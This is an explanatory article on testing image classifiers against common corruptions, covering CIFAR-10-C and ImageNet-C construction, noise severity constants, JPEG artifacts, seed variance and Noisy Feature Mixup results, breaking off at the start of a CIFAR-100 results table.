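# Testing Image Classifiers on Common Corruptions: Fixed Severity Levels, Noise Tests and Reporting Across Random Seeds

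## What corruption robustness is and what a test of it needs

Corruption robustness is how well an image classifier keeps giving correct answers when its input images are noisy, blurred, badly lit, heavily compressed or degraded in some other ordinary way. A corruption is a distortion that leaves the correct label unchanged (a noisy photograph of a frog is still a photograph of a frog) and isn't designed to fool a particular model. To measure robustness, a tester applies known distortions at known strengths to labelled images and counts how many the classifier still gets right. Two testers can follow this procedure and get very different results for the same type of classifier, because it leaves many choices to the tester.

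### Classifiers, datasets and training seeds

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's predicted labels match the correct labels on a training set. The tester then runs the network on a test set of images that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly, and error is the share it labels incorrectly. For datasets with very many classes, researchers often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true label is among the network's five most probable predictions. "Accuracy" alone means top-1 accuracy, which counts only the most probable prediction.

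Most work on small images uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, which leaves 500 training and 100 test images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. With 10,000 test images, classifying one more image correctly raises accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

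ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR. The version almost everyone uses comes from a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images. The photographs vary in size, so testers typically resize them and crop them to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image.

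Data augmentation means altering the training images at random, for instance by shifting or mirroring them, so that the network learns from more varied examples. It can greatly reduce errors even on clean images. Krizhevsky's baseline network had an error rate of 18% on the CIFAR-10 test set without augmentation and 11% with it. Augmentation can also affect the results of corruption tests, because some augmentations add noise or blur, which means the network has trained on images similar to those in the test.

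Training also involves chance, through the initial weights, the order of the training images and the augmentation. The training seed is the number that starts the random generator behind all three. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, uses the term training configuration for everything except the seed: the data, the network design, the optimisation method and its settings. One of Jordan's configurations averaged 94.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across seeds, but some seeds gave networks above 95%.

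Setting a seed may not control all the randomness in training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training, as another source of randomness. Some of the fast numerical routines that training software uses also give very slightly different results each time. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) points out that no seed controls these differences; a user can only turn the behaviour on or off. Researchers can also leave a source of randomness unvaried by mistake. For *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, the researchers trained with three seeds and later noted that the seed had set the initial weights and the dropout but not the order of the data. All three runs went through the training examples in the same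 order, so the reported spread leaves out one source of variation.

### The definition, and how it differs from adversarial robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the definition that most later work follows. Let D be the distribution that images x and their labels y come from, and let C be a set of corruptions, each of them a function c that turns a clean image into a corrupted one. The corruption robustness of f is

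$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

The probability P is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly after a given corruption, which is its accuracy under that corruption. The expectation E averages this accuracy over the corruptions, weighting each by roughly how often it occurs in the world.

Suppose C contains only noise and blur, and a classifier gets 60% of noisy images and 80% of blurred images right. If the two are equally common, its corruption robustness is 70%. If blur is three times as common as noise, the same classifier's robustness is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 80% = 75%. Real frequencies are hard to obtain, and they differ between a phone camera and a car's camera, so Hendrycks and Dietterich's own benchmark gives every type of corruption equal weight.

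Adversarial robustness concerns distortions that somebody has chosen in order to make a specific classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here δ is a change to the pixel values, the double bars denote its size, and b is a small upper limit on that size. Taking the minimum selects the most damaging change within the limit. The formula applies a single δ to every image, though in practice attackers usually compute a new one for each. Corruption robustness is therefore an average over distortions chosen without regard to the classifier, while adversarial robustness is a worst case over small distortions tailored to it. As a result, testers can build a corrupted test set once and run every model on it, but an adversarial test needs a new search for each model.

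Whether common corruptions or adversarial noise deserves more attention depends on the threat. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, argued that carefully chosen noise is unlikely to occur in practice, whereas poor cameras and lossy transmission are common. That seems right for most uses, but not for those where someone gains from a wrong answer.

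### White noise and salt-and-pepper noise

Two corruptions are simple enough to define in one line each. The definitions are easiest to write with pixel values from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). A tester gets these by dividing the stored values, which range from 0 to 255, by 255.

White noise adds an independent random number to every value:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

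Each ε comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the noise strength. The clip operation sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, since an image file cannot store values outside that range.

Salt-and-pepper noise, or impulse noise, replaces pixel values instead of shifting them. Each pixel becomes 0 with probability γ/2, becomes 1 with probability γ/2, and otherwise stays the same. One way to do this is to draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and set the pixel to 0 if u is below γ/2 and to 1 if u is above 1 − γ/2.

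The table shows a worked example of both kinds of noise on a row of five grey pixels, with σ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4. The cut-offs for u in the second kind are therefore 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value x | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian draw ε | −0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| x + 0.2ε | −0.08 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
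| **White noise** (clipped) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Even draw u | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| **Salt-and-pepper noise** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 |

White noise changed all five pixels, most of them moderately, while salt-and-pepper noise turned two black or white and left the other three unchanged. Clipping also weakens white noise near the ends of the scale, so pixel 5 changed by only 0.05 instead of 0.22. The values of ε and u make up the noise draw, which is separate from the training seed. A tester can change the draw or the seed while keeping the other fixed.

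The formulas don't show whether impulse noise in a colour image is applied to each colour value separately or to whole pixels. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, applied it to the red, green and blue values separately, which produces coloured specks. In *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the noise turns whole pixels black or white. If γ is 0.1, whole-pixel noise alters about 10% of pixels, while separate noise changes at least one colour value in about 27% of them (1 − 0.9³).

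White noise and salt-and-pepper noise can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Noisy Feature Mixup*, Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. Its average accuracy was 94.6% on clean test images, 56.3% under white noise with σ = 0.3, and 55.2% under salt-and-pepper noise with γ = 0.1.

### Fragility studies before 2019

Researchers had known about this weakness for some years. In their 2016 study, Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images under blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. Compression did little harm until it was severe, but blur and noise greatly reduced accuracy. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 90 on the 0-to-255 scale (about 0.35 on the scale above), average accuracy fell below 20% on images that people could still recognise easily. *Examining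 the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) simulated the blur from a badly focused lens. At its strongest setting, this blur reduced the top-5 accuracy of VGG-16, a popular network at the time, from 90.88% to 60.97%.

Commercial systems had the same problem. Hosseini and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images and raised the density of impulse noise in steps of 5% until Google's image-labelling service returned completely different labels. This took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every image. Their test falls between the two kinds of robustness because the noise was random, but they increased it for each image until the service failed. Filtering out the noise first restored most of the original labels.

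People generally recognize noisy and blurred images better than the networks they have been compared with, so lost information alone can't explain the networks' errors. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to tell ten breeds of dog apart in noisy and blurred photographs. People beat all three networks, even after the researchers had fine-tuned the networks (trained them a little further) on the same type of distortion. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed people each image for a fifth of a second. A small amount of uniform noise, which takes its random values evenly from a fixed range, cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.91% to 44.02%, while people's accuracy fell only from 80.50% to 75.13%. Only five people took part in the noise experiment, but the gap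 is far too wide for this to matter much. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the comparison to twelve distortions. They found that people did better on nearly all of them and that training a network on one kind of noise did not protect it against another.

These studies agree on the main point, but their numbers are nearly impossible to compare. "Noise" meant Gaussian noise in one, uniform noise in another and impulse noise in a third. *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018) used Gaussian noise with the same random value in all three colour channels, which looks grey instead of coloured. Some studies tested 1,000 classes, some 16 and some ten, and some reported top-5 accuracy. A researcher with a new training method could choose the distortions and strengths that made it look good, and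 the next researcher could choose different ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich called these problems "moving goal posts and result cherry picking" and built a shared benchmark to prevent them. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five fixed severity levels. They published a CIFAR-10 counterpart, CIFAR-10-C, at the same time.

### The choices a tester makes

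A shared benchmark settles some questions and leaves others to the tester, and plenty of researchers still design their own tests.

A corruption test starts with a choice of images. CIFAR is attractive mainly because it takes little compute, but it may be a poor stand-in for larger photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the paper that was replaced in 2019, reported that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. A comparison between models is fairest when every model gets the same corrupted copies, as in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, so that no model benefits from an easier draw of noise.

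A test also needs a set of corruptions and a range of strengths for them. Networks cope with compression far better than with noise, so a list heavy on noise will make most of them look worse. Strengths also vary between papers. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses three levels of Gaussian noise, with σ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, chosen after preliminary experiments so that the damage looked comparable to that from its other corruptions. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses nine levels, from 0.08 to 1.20, and at the highest the typical shift is larger than the whole distance from black to white. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves severity level 5 out of its ImageNet-C evaluation, on the grounds that the object is often no longer visible. An average over levels 1 to 4 will normally be higher than one over all five, so readers need to know which levels were included.

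The tester must then combine these accuracies into one score. This can be a plain average or the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides the model's error on each corruption by a reference model's error before averaging, so that hard corruptions don't dominate.

The number of training runs depends mostly on the budget. Lim and colleagues averaged results over five seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on ImageNet because of computing costs. With a single run per method, a tester cannot tell a small improvement from a lucky seed.

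Finally, the tester has to decide what the model may train on, which can affect the result more than any other choice. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on a mix of sharp and defocused images, and its top-5 accuracy under their strongest defocus blur rose from 60.97% to 87.01%. That gain is useful to anyone who expects that blur, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle a distortion it had not trained on. In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the benchmark's corruptions. In their 2019 version, they only discourage the practice and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it.

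## Building a corrupted CIFAR test set at fixed severity levels

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images under 19 kinds of corruption, each at five fixed strengths. CIFAR-100-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-100, and ImageNet-C differs mainly in image size, corruption strengths and file format. A tester who knows the short procedure for building these sets can make new ones and avoid misreading results on the published ones.

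### From a clean image to a corrupted file

The tester picks one corruption and one strength and puts all 10,000 test images through the same steps:

1. Divide the stored pixel values by 255.
2. Apply the corruption.
3. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply by 255 and convert to whole numbers, since each value has to fit in 8 bits (0 to 255).
5. Give the corrupted image the label of the original.

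The tester then repeats this at the other four strengths, and for every other corruption.

Dividing a stored value of 120 by 255 gives 0.471. If the white noise has σ = 0.10 and the Gaussian draw is 1.3, the noise adds 0.13, giving 0.601, or 153.15 on the stored scale. Converting this to a whole number leaves 153. This rounding hardly matters, because even the weakest white noise in CIFAR-10-C has a standard deviation of about 10 steps on the stored scale.

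*CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) stores each corruption in its own file, as a .npy array of numbers. The first 10,000 images in a file have severity level 1 and the last 10,000 have level 5, so the level 3 images are numbers 20,000 to 29,999, counting from zero. The file labels.npy holds the labels for all the others.

Each corruption has 10,000 images at each of 5 severity levels, or 50,000 in total, so 19 corruptions make 950,000 images, which matches the total in rbalestr-lab's *cifar10 c*. The 15 main corruptions alone make 750,000. At 3,072 bytes per image, all 19 corruptions take up 2.9 GB, the size of the official download. The full set contains only 10,000 different photographs, each in 95 corrupted versions, so a mislabeled photograph can count against a model 95 times.

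### The 15 main corruptions and the four extra ones

Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted the corruptions into four categories and added one extra corruption to each, so researchers can tune a method without using the main 15.

| Category | Main corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
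| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate |

The four kinds of noise work as follows, for a value x between 0 and 1:

- Gaussian noise is white noise, which adds σε to every value. It imitates a camera sensor in low light.
- Shot noise imitates the uneven arrival of light particles. It draws a count from a Poisson distribution (the distribution of the number of independent random events) with mean cx, and divides the count by c. The result has mean x and standard deviation √(x/c), so a smaller c means stronger noise, and bright areas vary more than dark ones.
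- Impulse noise is salt-and-pepper noise on a fraction γ of the values, with red, green and blue treated separately.
- Speckle noise adds σxε. Like shot noise it grows with brightness, and a black pixel stays black.

Most of the other corruptions do what their names suggest. Frosted glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, and zoom blur averages several enlarged copies of the image. Frost overlays part of a photograph of real ice. Fog adds a random cloud pattern and rescales the result to the original range of pixel values. Contrast moves every pixel value towards the image's average, elastic transformation stretches small regions, and pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours weaker or stronger.

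The four categories mix causes with appearances, because weather is a cause and blur is a visible effect. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They give each degradation a cause (the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or the transfer of data) and one of eleven visible effects, such as noise, blur or a colour shift, and combine these causes and effects into twelve groups. A badly focused lens, a moving camera and excessive smoothing by software can all produce similar blur, but lens blur depends on distance, while software blur is often the same across the image. A model that handles one kind may therefore fail on another. Classifying a degradation takes some judgement because it can have several causes, and Becker and colleagues present their assignments as conventions.

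### The strength of the noise at each level

The generation code sets each severity level with a short list of constants. The values below come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. The copy's header lists changes to image-size handling and motion blur, and the removal of an adversarial method, but no change to the noise.

| Noise and dataset | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
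|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian σ, CIFAR | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian σ, ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Impulse γ, CIFAR | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Impulse γ, ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Shot c, CIFAR | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Shot c, ImageNet | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Speckle σ, CIFAR | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
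| Speckle σ, ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The noise in CIFAR-10-C is far weaker than in ImageNet-C. Its strongest Gaussian level, σ = 0.10, lies between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. This is probably because an object in a large photograph covers many more pixels, so its shape survives noise that would hide it in a 32 by 32 image. Lim and colleagues used white noise with σ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, three times the strongest Gaussian level in CIFAR-10-C.

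At level 5 on CIFAR, the constants for Gaussian, shot and speckle noise all give a standard deviation of 0.10 on a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5). Impulse noise is somewhat stronger by the same measure, since it moves 7% of mid-grey values by 0.5, a root-mean-square change of 0.13. In a colour image, it alters at least one colour value in about 20% of pixels.

The two sets of constants are easy to confuse because both are numbered 1 to 5. The noise levels in *ConwayNet* begin with the five ImageNet values, and the paper applies them to CIFAR-10 images as well. Its level 1 is therefore as strong as level 3 of CIFAR-10-C, and its level 2 is stronger than CIFAR-10-C's level 5.

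### Published files and regenerated noise

Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that people use the published files, "so that evaluation is deterministic and consistent", although the code can also generate the corruptions while a model is being tested. Eleven of the 19 corruptions involve chance. These include the four kinds of noise, motion blur, which has a random direction, and fog, which has a different random pattern in each image. Two testers who generate their own images will therefore get different ones from the same settings.

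How much the noise draw can change a score is easy to bound. Let pᵢ be the probability, over all possible draws, that a model classifies image i correctly. With N images and independent noise, the standard deviation of the accuracy from one draw to the next is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

For one corruption at one level, N is 10,000, so the standard deviation of accuracy across noise draws is at most 0.5 percentage points. It would be that high only if the model had a 50% chance of classifying each image correctly. If that were true of a fifth of the images and the model always gave the same answer on the rest, the standard deviation would be 0.22 points, and averaging over five levels would reduce it to 0.10. A new noise draw therefore can't explain a gap of several points, but it could reverse the order of two nearly equal models.

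Differences in software may matter more, because they can shift every image in the same direction. YAMLE's copy of the code uses a different method for motion blur. For frosted glass blur, it shuffles all the pixels in one operation, which is faster than the original's loop over individual pixels. Either change may produce images that differ from the original ones. Testers can avoid this problem by using the published files. TorchUncertainty, a library that can load CIFAR-10-C, includes a checksum for the download (a short code computed from the file's contents), which matches the one on the official page. A tester whose copy passes this check has the same pixels as others who use the published files.

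The published files offer only five severity levels and one noise draw. *ConwayNet* generated its own noise because no published set covered the whole range from clean images to pure noise. It gave every network in a comparison the same corrupted images, and it reports that its procedure gives the same results on CIFAR-10-C and on MNIST-C, a corrupted set of handwritten digits. That is reassuring for noise on small images, but it doesn't cover blur or weather. A tester who generates new images can get most of the benefit of published files by saving the images once and running every model on the saved copies.

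### JPEG compression in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted versions of each of 50,000 photographs, or 3.75 million images. Uncompressed, they would take up about 560 GB, which is probably why Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEG files. As they point out, this means that an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

Saving corrupted images as JPEG files can greatly change a classifier's measured accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on images with added Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they applied level-5 Gaussian noise in memory, without saving the images, but 10% on the published JPEG files for the same corruption and level. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

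The table gives their results for this network and for an ordinary Inception v3, as accuracy in percent averaged over the five levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG files | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
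| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 35.8 |

Training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 points when the test images were corrupted in memory, but by less than 4 on the JPEG files. It also lowered accuracy on fog by 6 points in memory and by almost nothing on the files. Two groups could therefore test the same method on "ImageNet-C" and disagree about both how much it helps and how much it harms accuracy.

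The network had learned to handle noise that is independent at every pixel. JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, and white noise is largely fine detail, so even light compression changes the noise's structure. This fits the large losses on the three noise corruptions. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the ordinary network's losses of 9 points on defocus blur and 6 on the lightest fog (67.3% to 61.3%), because Dodge and Karam had found that compression does little harm until it is severe. Another difference between the two versions, such as image size, may have contributed.

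*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions as separate tests. For 18 corruptions, it reports accuracy both on images corrupted in memory and on the published files. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its .npy files store pixel values exactly, so JPEG artifacts appear only in the JPEG compression test.

### What a severity number means

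A higher level of a corruption is usually harder than a lower one, but level 3 of one corruption is often much harder or easier than level 3 of another. Ford and colleagues tested three versions of a Wide ResNet, a common network design, on CIFAR-10-C. They trained one normally, one on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1), and one adversarially, using images altered to fool the network. The first column below gives accuracy in percent on level-3 fog, and the others give averages over all five levels.

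| Training | Fog, level 3 | Fog | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 90.4 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| With Gaussian noise | 77.9 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 81.5 |
| Adversarial | 79.2 | 72.7 | 82.8 | 68.8 |

The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of about 95%, and level-3 fog lowered it by only one point. Even at level 5, it classified 76.6% of foggy images correctly, well above its average for noise. For the network trained on noise, fog is much harder than noise. Renumbering the levels could not fix this, because strengths that made fog and noise equally hard for one of these networks would make them unequal for another.

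Closely related corruptions can also differ. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, starts to drop visibly at level 3 of ImageNet-C for Gaussian noise, but only at level 4 for shot noise. Yet at level 3 the two are about equally strong on a mid-grey pixel, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.20 respectively.

The steps between levels are also uneven across corruptions. *CrowdCC* (2026) tests crowd-counting models under 23 corruptions at three levels. On average, every corruption does more damage at each higher level. When distant parts of the scene are out of focus, the average relative degradation rises from 17.71% at the lightest level to 181.89% at the highest, but for several other corruptions the level matters much less.

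For some corruptions, different severity levels change the image in different ways. On CIFAR images, saturate multiplies colour strength by 0.3 and 0.1 at levels 1 and 2, which drains the colour, and by 1.5, 2 and 2.5 at levels 3 to 5, which exaggerates it. Level 3 may well be milder than level 2, so a plot of accuracy against severity can have a bump in the middle that comes from these multipliers rather than from the model.

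### Setting severity by eye, by a model's errors or by image similarity

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their levels as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", but they give no rule for choosing the steps. They compensate for unequal difficulty only afterwards, through the mean corruption error. A tester who designs a new set can choose the strengths in three main ways.

The simplest way to choose severity levels is by eye. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* took its salt-and-pepper levels from one earlier study and based its blur levels on another, halving two of them. It then used Gaussian noise that looked about as damaging as the rest. Its mildest Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1, equals the strongest in CIFAR-10-C. Choosing by eye keeps the objects recognisable, but in studies before 2019 people coped with noise much better than most networks did,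 so distortions that look equally bad to a person may affect a classifier very differently. Informal choices are also easy to misreport. The paper's text gives the mild level of salt-and-pepper noise as 0.1, while its table gives 0.05.

A tester can instead strengthen each corruption until a reference model's accuracy falls by a chosen amount. Mu and Gilmer (2019) used a loose form of this method in *MNIST-C*. They began with 31 corruptions of MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. They tuned the strength of each until it hurt the accuracy of convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and checked by eye that the digits were still readable. They then picked 15 corruptions that looked different from one another and caused different failures, and published each at a single strength.

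Their standard network classified 99.22% of clean digits correctly and 91.21% of corrupted ones, so its error rate rose about elevenfold. Its accuracy varied widely between corruptions, from 98.26% under shot noise to 56.33% on digits shifted to one side. Its results were also a poor predictor of how other models would perform. With extra brightness, it scored 97.32%, while a capsule network (an alternative design) scored 19.67% and one adversarially trained network scored 10.36%.

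Tuning corruption strengths to expose one type of network could also bias the test by making that type look unusually weak. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the standard network had the best average of the six models Mu and Gilmer tested. The other five scored between 77.60% and 82.46%.

The remaining option is to measure how much the corruption changes the image, without using a classifier's accuracy at all. Becker and colleagues did this for the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions on photographs from COCO, a dataset for object detection. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

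$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared change in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, and a lower PSNR means a stronger distortion. For white noise without clipping, MSE would equal σ², so the ImageNet constants would give a PSNR of 21.9 dB at level 1 and 8.4 dB at level 5. Becker and colleagues measured 22.3 dB and 10.6 dB. Clipping should produce a small gap at level 1 and a larger one at level 5, since stronger noise pushes more values past black or white. At level 5, the typical change to a pixel value is about 0.29, although σ is 0.38.

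Another of their measures, LPIPS, compares two images by the responses they produce inside a trained neural network, with a higher number meaning a stronger distortion. At level 3, fog is a stronger corruption than Gaussian noise by PSNR (12.3 dB for fog and 15.8 dB for noise) but a weaker one by LPIPS (0.31 and 0.51). SSIM, a measure of structural change that they also used, ranks fog as stronger, as PSNR does.

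The table lists ten of these corruptions with the in-memory accuracy of Ford and colleagues' ordinary Inception v3, to show which measure more closely matches how difficult each corruption is for a classifier. All figures are averages over the five levels.

| Corruption | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Inception v3 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass blur | 22.1 | 0.38 | 26.4 |
| Zoom blur | 17.8 | 0.44 | 31.6 |
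| Impulse noise | 15.0 | 0.50 | 38.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.2 | 0.50 | 40.3 |
| Defocus blur | 22.5 | 0.41 | 40.3 |
| Pixelation | 25.3 | 0.22 | 42.8 |
| Contrast | 14.6 | 0.37 | 45.2 |
| Elastic transformation | 16.5 | 0.38 | 46.8 |
| JPEG compression | 26.4 | 0.31 | 56.2 |
| Fog | 12.6 | 0.30 | 60.0 |

LPIPS ranks the corruptions roughly in order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The main exceptions are pixelation and frosted glass blur. PSNR is a poor guide to difficulty, since it rates fog as the strongest corruption when fog is the easiest of the ten for this network. Fog changes nearly every pixel a lot, but smoothly, so outlines remain visible. The comparison isn't conclusive because it involves only one network and two different sets of photographs. Becker and colleagues offer the measures as descriptions of the images and warn against using them as a stand-in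 for difficulty.

Their measurements are more useful for finding irregular levels within one corruption. Saturate has an LPIPS of 0.19 at level 2 and only 0.08 at level 3, as expected from its constants. Elastic transformation drops from 0.51 to 0.21 between the same levels because its ImageNet constants switch from large distortions to small local ones. They also found that "Gaussian blur" in ImageNet-C and in a set designed for image-quality research are different distortions with different strengths at each level.

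Becker and colleagues keep the original levels and report the measured strength beside them, so older results remain comparable. Testers who build their own test set should at least publish the constants for each level. Otherwise, a reader who sees "Gaussian noise, severity 3" on CIFAR-10 can't tell whether σ was 0.08, as in CIFAR-10-C, or 0.18, as in ImageNet-C and *ConwayNet*.

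## Testing with white noise and salt-and-pepper noise at chosen strengths

Instead of using published files, a tester can add noise to the clean test images at chosen strengths. In a noise sweep, the tester picks several values of σ for white noise, or of γ for salt-and-pepper noise, corrupts the whole test set at each value and plots accuracy against strength. A sweep takes a few lines of code, works on any dataset, and shows at what strength a network starts to fail. Sweeps can be very fine. *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) used 51 values of σ on CIFAR-10, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01. Lim and colleagues list only three values of each noise in their tables, but their paper is a good case to work through because it compares many training methods and shows most of what can go wrong.

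### How Noisy Feature Mixup trains a network

Noisy Feature Mixup builds on mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends two training images and their labels. If a blend is 70% frog and 30% truck, the network should give "frog" a probability of 0.7 and "truck" 0.3. Manifold mixup blends the numbers that the network computes partway between image and label, in what is known as a hidden layer. Noisy Feature Mixup adds noise to either kind of blend. Each training step works as follows:

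1. Pick a layer at random from a fixed list, which can include the input image itself.
2. Run two batches of images through the network up to that layer, which gives two sets of values, a and b.
3. Draw a share λ between 0 and 1, compute m = λa + (1 − λ)b, and blend the labels in the same shares.
4. Add noise to every value of m.
5. Run the rest of the network on the noisy values and update the weights.

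The noise in step 4 has a part that grows with the value and a part that doesn't:

$$\tilde m = (1+\sigma_{\text{mult}}\,\xi_1)\,m + \sigma_{\text{add}}\,\xi_2$$

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are random numbers, and the usual settings are σ_mult = 0.2 and σ_add = 0.4. If m is 0.5, ξ₁ is 1 and ξ₂ is −0.5, the result is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4. The setting α controls the blending. With α = 1, every share λ is equally likely, while a small α makes most blends nearly identical to one of the two originals. The network adds no noise of its own during testing.

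### Accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet

Lim and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and a wider version on CIFAR-100, with five training seeds for each method. The tables give average accuracy in percent. "With white noise" means ordinary training on noisy images. CutMix augments images by pasting a patch of one into another.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | γ = 0.02 | γ = 0.04 | γ = 0.1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
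|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 86.3 | 76.1 | 55.2 | 90.4 | 76.7 | 56.3 |
| With white noise | 94.4 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 64.9 | 94.0 | 87.5 | 71.2 |
| Mixup | 95.6 | 87.1 | 76.1 | 55.2 | 93.2 | 85.4 | 71.8 |
| CutMix | 96.3 | 90.9 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 86.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Manifold mixup | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 92.7 | 82.7 | 67.6 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 95.4 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 83.0 |

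| CIFAR-100 training | Clean | γ = 0.02 | γ = 0.04 | γ = 0.1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
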